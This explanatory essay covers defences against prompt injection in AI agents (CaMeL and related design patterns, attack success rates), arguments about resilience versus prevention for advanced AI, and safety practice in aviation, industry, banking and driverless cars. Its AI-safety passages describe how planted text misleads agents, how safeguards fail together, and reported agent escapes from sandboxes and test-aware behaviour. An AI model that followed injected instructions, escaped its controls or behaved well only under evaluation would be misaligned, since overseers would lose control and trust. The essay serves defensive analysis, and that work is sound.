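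Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why this remedy isn't available for language models. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The airline's rules, the passenger's message and the text of the certificate all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, train the model to give instructions in them less weight, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack harder,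 but the underlying technology doesn't separate instructions from data.

Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater powers on the outsider's behalf. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises against using a language model if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

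The problem is difficult partly because people often want a model to act on what it reads. When a clerk forwards a passenger's email and asks the agent to deal with it, the email is supposed to influence what the agent does. The agent has to fulfil the passenger's request for a later flight and ignore the request for an undeserved refund, but it can't tell the two apart by their form.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

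System-side engineers assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. David C recommends that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the airline's agent reads a passenger's message, it should be able to do only what the passenger could do on the airline's website.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways of doing this:

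| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results; a hostile user can choose only from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
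| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads outside text | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify the values that the program handles |
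| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Affect the query but not the later reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. An airline chatbot that used the action selector could send a passenger the refund form but couldn't discuss whether the passenger qualified.

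CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) designed, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. At the airline, a clerk might ask it to send Maria Silva's new itinerary to the address in her latest email. A *privileged* model turns this request into a short program with three steps:

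1. Fetch Maria Silva's latest email.
2. Have another model find the address in it.
3. Send the itinerary to that address.

The privileged model writes the program from the clerk's request and never sees the email. A *quarantined* model reads the email in the second step, but it has no tools and can only return a value. A conventional program called the interpreter carries out the steps. If the email contains an instruction to cancel the booking, the interpreter does not cancel it, because the program has no cancellation step.

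The email could still mislead the quarantined model into returning a stranger's address. The interpreter therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a set of rules. The airline might have a rule that an itinerary can go only to an address already in the booking. If the call breaks the rule, the interpreter can block it or ask the clerk to confirm, as TechSpot explains. Asking the clerk brings back the weakness of human approval that Anthropic's experiment revealed.

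Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before any step runs. For example, an airline could require a supervisor's approval before every group cancellation. A *model checker*, a tool that examines every path through a program, would look for a path that reaches a group cancellation without that approval. If it found one, the privileged model would get a description of the path and try to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

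CaMeL's protection has gaps. It trusts the person who makes the request, which is reasonable when that person is a clerk but not when it is a passenger, who may be the attacker. For passenger requests, the airline would have to write the plan itself and treat each message as data. The interpreter can also miss indirect influence, a flaw that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) credits *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) with identifying. For example, a program might choose between two refund amounts from the airline's own price list based on the contents of an email. The chosen amount could keep its "trusted" label even though the email determined the choice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several cooperating agents, and the extended design has the same flaw.

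### The cost in completed tasks

These restrictions also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. In the later *Kairos* (2026) comparison, CaMeL again completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Defences that only add warnings to the prompt preserved the agent's usefulness but hardly reduced successful attacks.

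Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's published code for its test. Both teams found a large loss, but its exact size is therefore uncertain.

A defence may be able to block most attacks without making the agent much less useful for ordinary work. In a test with relatively open-ended tasks, the Kairos system, which enforces security rules at the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. It completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as the undefended agent's 53.3%. While under attack, however, it completed only 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% without the defence, so attackers may still be able to disrupt the service even when they can't steal anything.

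This kind of defence reduces performance most when an agent can't know in advance what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. Plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker couldn't add actions to the plan, but could use misleading content on the screen to send the agent down a branch written for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's rules about data, because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. The same click could log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the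 pointer.

### What security agencies advise

Government agencies mostly favour building systems that tolerate AI failures. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice telling organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). For riskier uses, it recommended sandboxes that block network connections by default. The NCSC also recommended giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and ensuring that staff can stop the agent immediately. It was still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

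Agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain had already published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) in May. They ask organisations to work out what could go wrong and to consider whether something other than an agent could do a repetitive task with less risk. The NCSC's own summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is more encouraging about repetitive tasks that are well understood and low-risk. The NCSC advises organisations to start small and "plan for failure".

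### Why resistance in the model still matters

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. But people want such agents, and some jobs require the combination of access that makes an agent dangerous. In a snowstorm, the airline's agent has to read notices from airports and other carriers, use them to decide what to do, and change hundreds of bookings. A plan written before the agent reads them would be of little use. If the airline lets the agent decide as it goes, it relies heavily on the model's ability to tell a genuine notice from a planted instruction.

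A model's resistance to attack also matters inside a restricted system. CaMeL can stop an email from adding a payment, but if the quarantined model has to judge whether the email describes a bereavement, hostile text may still influence its judgement. It is easier for the airline to write a rule about where an itinerary goes than about what counts as convincing evidence.

Developers have made models much harder to mislead during 2026. The following results come from developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models:

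| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer | About 0.4% on one attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% |
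| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |

The first row comes from VentureBeat, and the second from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's figures. The Opus 5 results are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and OpenAI's are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The tests differ too much to rank the two companies. Comparisons within one test are safer, and some show very large gains. In browser tests without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 80% against Opus 4.6 to under 1% against Mythos Preview, released about two months later.

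The setting affects whether an attack succeeds as much as the model does. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer, attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, and additional safeguards lowered that only to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

Newer models aren't always more resistant, either. After 100 attempts, attackers had succeeded about 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0% against the earlier Opus 4.7, according to *The model regressed. The harness shipped*. An airline that upgraded for a more capable agent would also have got one that was easier to mislead. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying model as the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection. But the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation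 somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That weakness could matter more to an airline, because passengers may say that a manager has already approved their refund.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, while OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. These statements are compatible because, by the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios only puts the success rate below about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind, and future attackers will try things the test didn't include. CaMeL's record of no successes in 629 attacks has the same statistical limits, but its design also helps explain the result, since the model that chooses the actions never reads the hostile text.

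### Making attacks unprofitable

Honest passengers make requests whether or not the agent is easy to fool, but a fraudster continues only while it pays. His expected gain from one attempt is

chance of success × what a misled agent can give away

If 3.77% of attempts succeed and the agent can pay $600, an attempt is worth about $23 on average. A model that fails a tenth as often would reduce this to $2.26, and so would a $60 limit on automatic payments. The two measures are equally good until someone finds a message that works every time. The model's average resistance then no longer helps, but the limit still caps each loss at $60. The more resistant model also protects things that a payment limit doesn't cover, such as other passengers' addresses.

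The airline can also limit the number of attempts. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their methods and their early failures can expose the attack. By Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, an attacker succeeds 63% of the time if allowed 100 attempts, but only 4.7% of the time if the airline suspends the account after the first attempt. Suspension helps much less if the attacker can easily open new accounts or has already practised on the same model elsewhere.

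## What if a single failure cannot be undone?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it. *Resilience* means coping with a danger after it has appeared, and learning from it. In his example, banning a risky medicine is anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases gives society resilience.

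This distinction differs from the one between model and system. The airline's payment check is part of the system, but it counts as anticipation because somebody foresaw late refunds and wrote a rule against them. Backups, spare cash and experienced clerks count as resilience because they help with unforeseen mistakes.

### When to prevent and when to recover

Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, mainly because the future is uncertain. People can prevent only the dangers they have thought of, and many of those never occur. The money they spend on prevention is then unavailable when a surprise comes. He also argued in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the book, that organisations hardly become resilient without facing adversity. An airline that had never lost a record might discover in its first real emergency that nobody knew how to restore one. Like Perrow, he doubted that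 adding safety devices always makes a nuclear plant safer.

He thought resilience was the worse strategy only if people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention it needs, and then act on that knowledge. The airline meets these conditions for late refunds, but not for a mistake that nobody has imagined.

Wildavsky's general case for resilience assumes that whoever suffers the first failure survives it and can still learn from it. This explains why he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Learning from a failure doesn't require being able to undo the harm. If the refund agent emails 180 passport scans to a stranger, the airline can't recall them, but it can block such emails the next day. But if a failure destroys the ability to respond, backups, fast repair and restore windows are worthless, and only measures that act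 beforehand can help.

In a simple model, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how much engineers learn from smaller accidents. Imagine a technology with 20 hidden defects, one of them fatal. The defects cause accidents one at a time in random order, and engineers repair each defect after its accident. If studying an ordinary accident has a 50% chance of also revealing the fatal defect in time to fix it, the risk of disaster is 10%. With a 20% chance the risk is 25%, and with a 5% chance it is 64%. Even if every ordinary accident revealed the fatal defect, the risk would be 5%, because the fatal defect could cause the first accident.

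### The dispute about advanced AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, argue for resilience in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which brought great change but slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They distinguish progress in AI methods from AI's adoption, which depends on how fast organisations can change. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan writes that transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

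Narayanan and Kapoor expect defects to appear while the stakes are still low, because organisations won't give a system important powers until it has worked well in lesser jobs. They would put many defences outside the model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the email arrives. They also warn that drastic measures to prevent superintelligence could backfire. If governments restricted AI to a few companies, each company would become a single point of failure.

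Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but that the methods must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. If they failed, nobody would be left to study the accident. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

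MIRI staff set out the supporting premises in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), arguing that AI will not stop at human ability and that superhuman AI will very probably pursue goals its makers did not intend. For the first premise, they point to Go, where within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares |
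|---|---|---|
| Speed | Institutions adopt AI slowly and have time to adapt | AI may pass human ability too quickly for anyone to adapt |
| Capability | People who use AI tools can keep control of advanced AI | Superhuman AI could defeat any defence people set up |
| Reversibility | Harm comes in survivable pieces that society can learn from | The first failure of superhuman AI is also the last |

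Whether a failure can be undone depends largely on how fast AI advances and how capable it becomes. Most failures will be survivable if defences keep pace with AI, but if AI suddenly outgrows them, people may learn little from small accidents about the large one, as in the calculation with a 5% chance. The two camps could therefore accept the same principle about when to rely on resilience and still support opposite policies.

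MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, which Wildavsky would class as anticipation. But nobody knows when the danger would come or how much prevention would be enough, so his conditions for anticipation are not met. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, his premise for resilience, that people can recover from failures, doesn't hold either. Neither strategy would then be safe by his standards, and people would have to compare the harm of an unnecessary halt with the harm of a mistake nobody survives.

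### What 2026 added

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI began to disclose this only at the end of July. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, to improve safety.

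Advocates of resilience would predict accidents that society survives and corrects, as happened here. But the agents escaped from their developer, and no customer had decided to trust them. Adopting AI slowly protects a hospital's patients from the hospital's own agents but not from anyone else's. Slow adoption is therefore weaker protection than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests. The incidents also don't show that society could recover if far more capable agents escaped.

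*AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises the related objection that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country that slows its own defences would fall behind attackers who don't slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor continue to oppose exceptional measures. Their later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

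In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the version of the alignment problem he considers most serious, and how engineers might learn to solve it before the dangerous attempt. (*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Engineers would first study the AI in situations where it could do no great harm even if it tried, and would then need to understand how its behaviour carries over to situations where it could do great harm. The airline does something similar when it tries the database agent on a copy of the bookings.

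Tests in harmless situations allow many attempts, but the evidence is useless if the AI behaves well only because it detects that the situation is harmless. This is hard to rule out, and researchers suspected it partly explained Claude Opus 5.5's clean record in the replay of the AI Security Institute's incident.

Some researchers expect most behaviour to stay good and still fear disaster. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are "pretty well aligned", yet he remains very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he is 80% confident that this will remain true up to early superintelligence, which gives a 72% chance of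 both. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe would still exceed 10%, because of the few inputs on which the models misbehave.

Even very rare failures are a problem for model-side engineers when a model is used at scale. If a model misbehaves on one request in a billion and receives a billion requests a day, it misbehaves about once a day. Most of those failures may be harmless, but a single one could be unsurvivable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to Subramani, still thinks that most of the danger comes from AI that consistently has the wrong goals, and that rare lapses matter mainly because they make such AI more likely.

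### Do alignment methods fail together?

Many AI companies take a middle position called *defence in depth*. Because no single safeguard is certain to work, they combine several, so that disaster requires all of them to fail at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and having ten gives no more protection than having one.

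As with voting among models, even a small weakness shared by all the safeguards accounts for most of the risk. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the total risk is at least 1%. But when a failure cannot be undone, nobody can use past disasters to measure the shared weakness beforehand.

Dung and Mai therefore examined seven alignment methods and asked which of seven conditions would undermine each:

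- **Cost:** safety makes the AI so expensive or weak that developers skip it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- **Spreading misalignment:** training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
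- **Difficult evaluation:** judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | All except cost |
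| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal signals linked to, say, dishonesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
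| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the results | Cost, bad generalisation |

The three cheapest ways of training a model, the first three in the table, share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three would give a developer much less protection than three independent safeguards. Bad generalisation threatens six of the seven methods. Among the more affordable methods, debate and representation engineering complement each other best, because only bad generalisation clearly undermines both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

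They call the analysis exploratory, and the entries are judgements rather than measurements. They also contradict themselves about iterated amplification, because their discussion counts deception and collusion against it too. Methods that share a weakness may not fail together, since one might resist a condition much better than another. The research priority they draw from this is still sensible, because a moderately reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others can be worth more than a better one that fails along with them.

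All seven methods work on the AI itself. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other outside controls, though they consider them promising additions. A firewall doesn't depend on how a model generalises from its training, so it should add more independent protection than another round of training would. But greater capability can defeat both kinds of safeguard. It makes a model's work harder for people to judge, and it helps the model find flaws in its surroundings, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from hardened virtual machines.

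### Why the risk was low in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer combines such arguments in practice. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting most of their behaviour. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which matters because some of its monitoring happens after the event, when it can limit reversible harm but is too late to prevent irreversible harm. Measures that block actions, such as sandboxes, can prevent both kinds of harm.

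Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also reports that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. A safeguard can't back up the others while it is missing, though neither point shows that a catastrophe was close.

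The research organisation METR, which evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

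The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A rough formula shows why the reason for the low risk matters:

risk = P(model attempts serious harm) × P(safeguards miss it) × P(model is capable enough to succeed)

Suppose a reviewer will say only that the first probability is below 10% and the second below 50%. If a model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable enough, the risk is below 1 in 20,000. If a stronger model with the same training and safeguards has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the limit rises to 1 in 40. The model's intentions and the barriers are no worse, but a probable lack of capability no longer keeps the risk low.

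These figures are invented, and a weak upper limit doesn't mean that the actual risk is high. METR's finding means that the evidence for alignment and safeguards was too weak to support the conclusion. Engineers on either side therefore can't cite the low risk as proof that training has worked or that the barriers would hold. For a stronger model, they would need better evidence of alignment or safeguards, and if a single failure would be unsurvivable, they could not collect that evidence by waiting for accidents.

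The time available to gather that evidence depends partly on how quickly AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much fuller access to non-public data, also found that the models of July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

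## How do safety-critical industries combine the two approaches?

Aircraft makers, chemical plants and banks have long had to decide how reliable a component must be and how much protection to build around it. Their rules require both reliability and protection, and the balance depends largely on whether the system can safely stop. A plant can usually shut down and a bank can suspend payments for an hour, but an aircraft in flight has to keep working.

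### Aviation

American and European rules don't allow any single failure on a large airliner to cause a catastrophe, so manufacturers install several copies of each critical computer. But identical copies share any mistake in their program, so the program has to be extremely good too. DO-178C, the main guidance on aviation software, sorts programs into levels by the worst harm a mistake could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (none). At level A, developers must link every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and their tests must exercise every condition that affects a decision in the code.

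Designers can partly substitute redundancy for stricter development standards. If a mistake in a single program could cause a catastrophe, its developers have to meet level A. If a catastrophe would require mistakes in two independent programs, companion guidance called ARP4754 also accepts developing both to level B. The designers then have to show that the programs are independent, which is difficult, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs.

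Learned components fit poorly into this scheme. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, describes two ways they differ from conventional software. Data, rather than instructions, determine what they do. Learning is also a statistical process, while conventional software is essentially deterministic. A trained network can still give the same output every time for the same input, but its makers can't know exactly how far its behaviour is from what they wanted.

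The white paper separates three sources of that gap. In a network that has to find the runway in a camera image, for example, the design may be unable to represent a perfect runway detector, the training photographs are only a sample of what pilots see, and training may settle on a version that is not the best available. Checks on the code reveal none of these problems, because no line of the program corresponds to "runway" and processing a single photograph runs nearly every calculation in the network.

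In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration treats AI that stays fixed after training separately from AI that keeps learning in service, and it wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went into more detail in a concept paper the same year. EASA asks for *learning assurance*, meaning evidence about the training data and the training process. It also accepts that engineers may not understand a model's inner workings well enough, and in that case it expects other protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. Sha's Simplex architecture would fit this well. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous AI for later. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for turning the approach into formal specifications.

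### Integrity levels

Factories and process plants use the IEC 61508 standard, which sets a numerical target for each safety function. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in 10 years, and the plant's owner can accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The relief system may then fail at most once in 500 demands. That puts it at *safety integrity level* (SIL) 2, which covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4.

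If the owner puts an AI in charge of the tank and the pressure now rises dangerously once a year, the relief system must fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which moves it up to SIL 3. The owner can therefore calculate how reliable the relief system must be to compensate for a less reliable model. The relief system contains no AI, so engineers can test it by the usual methods. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 or above.

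ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers AI more fully. It first distinguishes whether the AI makes decisions within the safety function, helps engineers develop that function, influences it from outside, or is completely separate from it. The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II they are not, but engineers can find other methods of showing that the technology has the necessary properties. For class III, nobody knows of such methods. A language model that decided when to open the relief valve would probably belong in class III, but these classes wouldn't matter if the same model only wrote the shift report. TR 5469 gives only guidance, but the two standards bodies have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would contain requirements.

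### Banks

British financial regulators require a bank to set a limit on disruption to each important service, map everything the service depends on, and show that it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025.

Banks also have to manage the quality of their models, under separate expectations on model risk. Shelby argues that the two sets of rules have hardly been connected. A credit model can be accurate, fair and well documented and still leave a bank unable to cope if its only supplier withdraws it. Model-risk teams handle model quality and resilience teams handle the loss of a supplier, but they rarely keep a common list of the AI their bank depends on.

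The resilience rules also cover a danger that no single bank can see. If many banks rent the same model, a fault in it would affect all of them at once. If they all plan to switch to the same second supplier in an emergency, that supplier may not have enough capacity for all of them. Since 2023 the British Treasury has been able to designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, which brings them under the regulators' supervision. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, about three quarters of firms already used AI, so this kind of concentration could matter soon.

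### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article gives no figures for the minimum accuracy required or for how far a good backup can make up for a weaker model.

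These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July. The EU regulates aircraft and cars under their own safety laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but future rules under those laws have to take it into account. The airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

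### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars provide the best data on how a learned component performs in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has several safeguards around its driving software. The cars drive only in areas that the regulator has approved, which Waymo maps in its California filings. They can signal remote staff for help. Before releasing a new version, the company compiles a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

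Waymo also publishes a running comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 180. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at intersections but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's total.

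The company counted its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It took the human figures from police records in the same counties and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also raised the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

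Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and independent researchers have found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies don't disclose. The institute considers the present reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

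The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so neither study shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's analysis also pools many versions of its software, and the latest may be better or worse than the average.

Deaths are so rare that even 271.3 million miles of driving is too little to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. If nobody had died in any crash involving Waymo over that distance, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 1.1 per 100 million, close to the human rate. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it doesn't offer its comparison with human drivers as proof that its cars are safe enough.

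### Closed freeway lanes

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, and its worst trouble in 2026 was there:

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | New restrictions, then a recall and new software in June |
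| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more | California banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the spring incidents to cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed both the model and the system. The new software recognised such zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

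On 5 November three Waymo driverless taxis drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It is keeping them off freeways until it has a software fix.

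Without the number of freeway miles before and after June, we can't tell from these counts whether the first fix made such incidents rarer, only that it was not enough. Another repair is also in doubt. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off again before the bus had finished its stop. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the new software failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the software. Taking the cars off freeways, by contrast, worked at once and did not require anyone to understand the fault.

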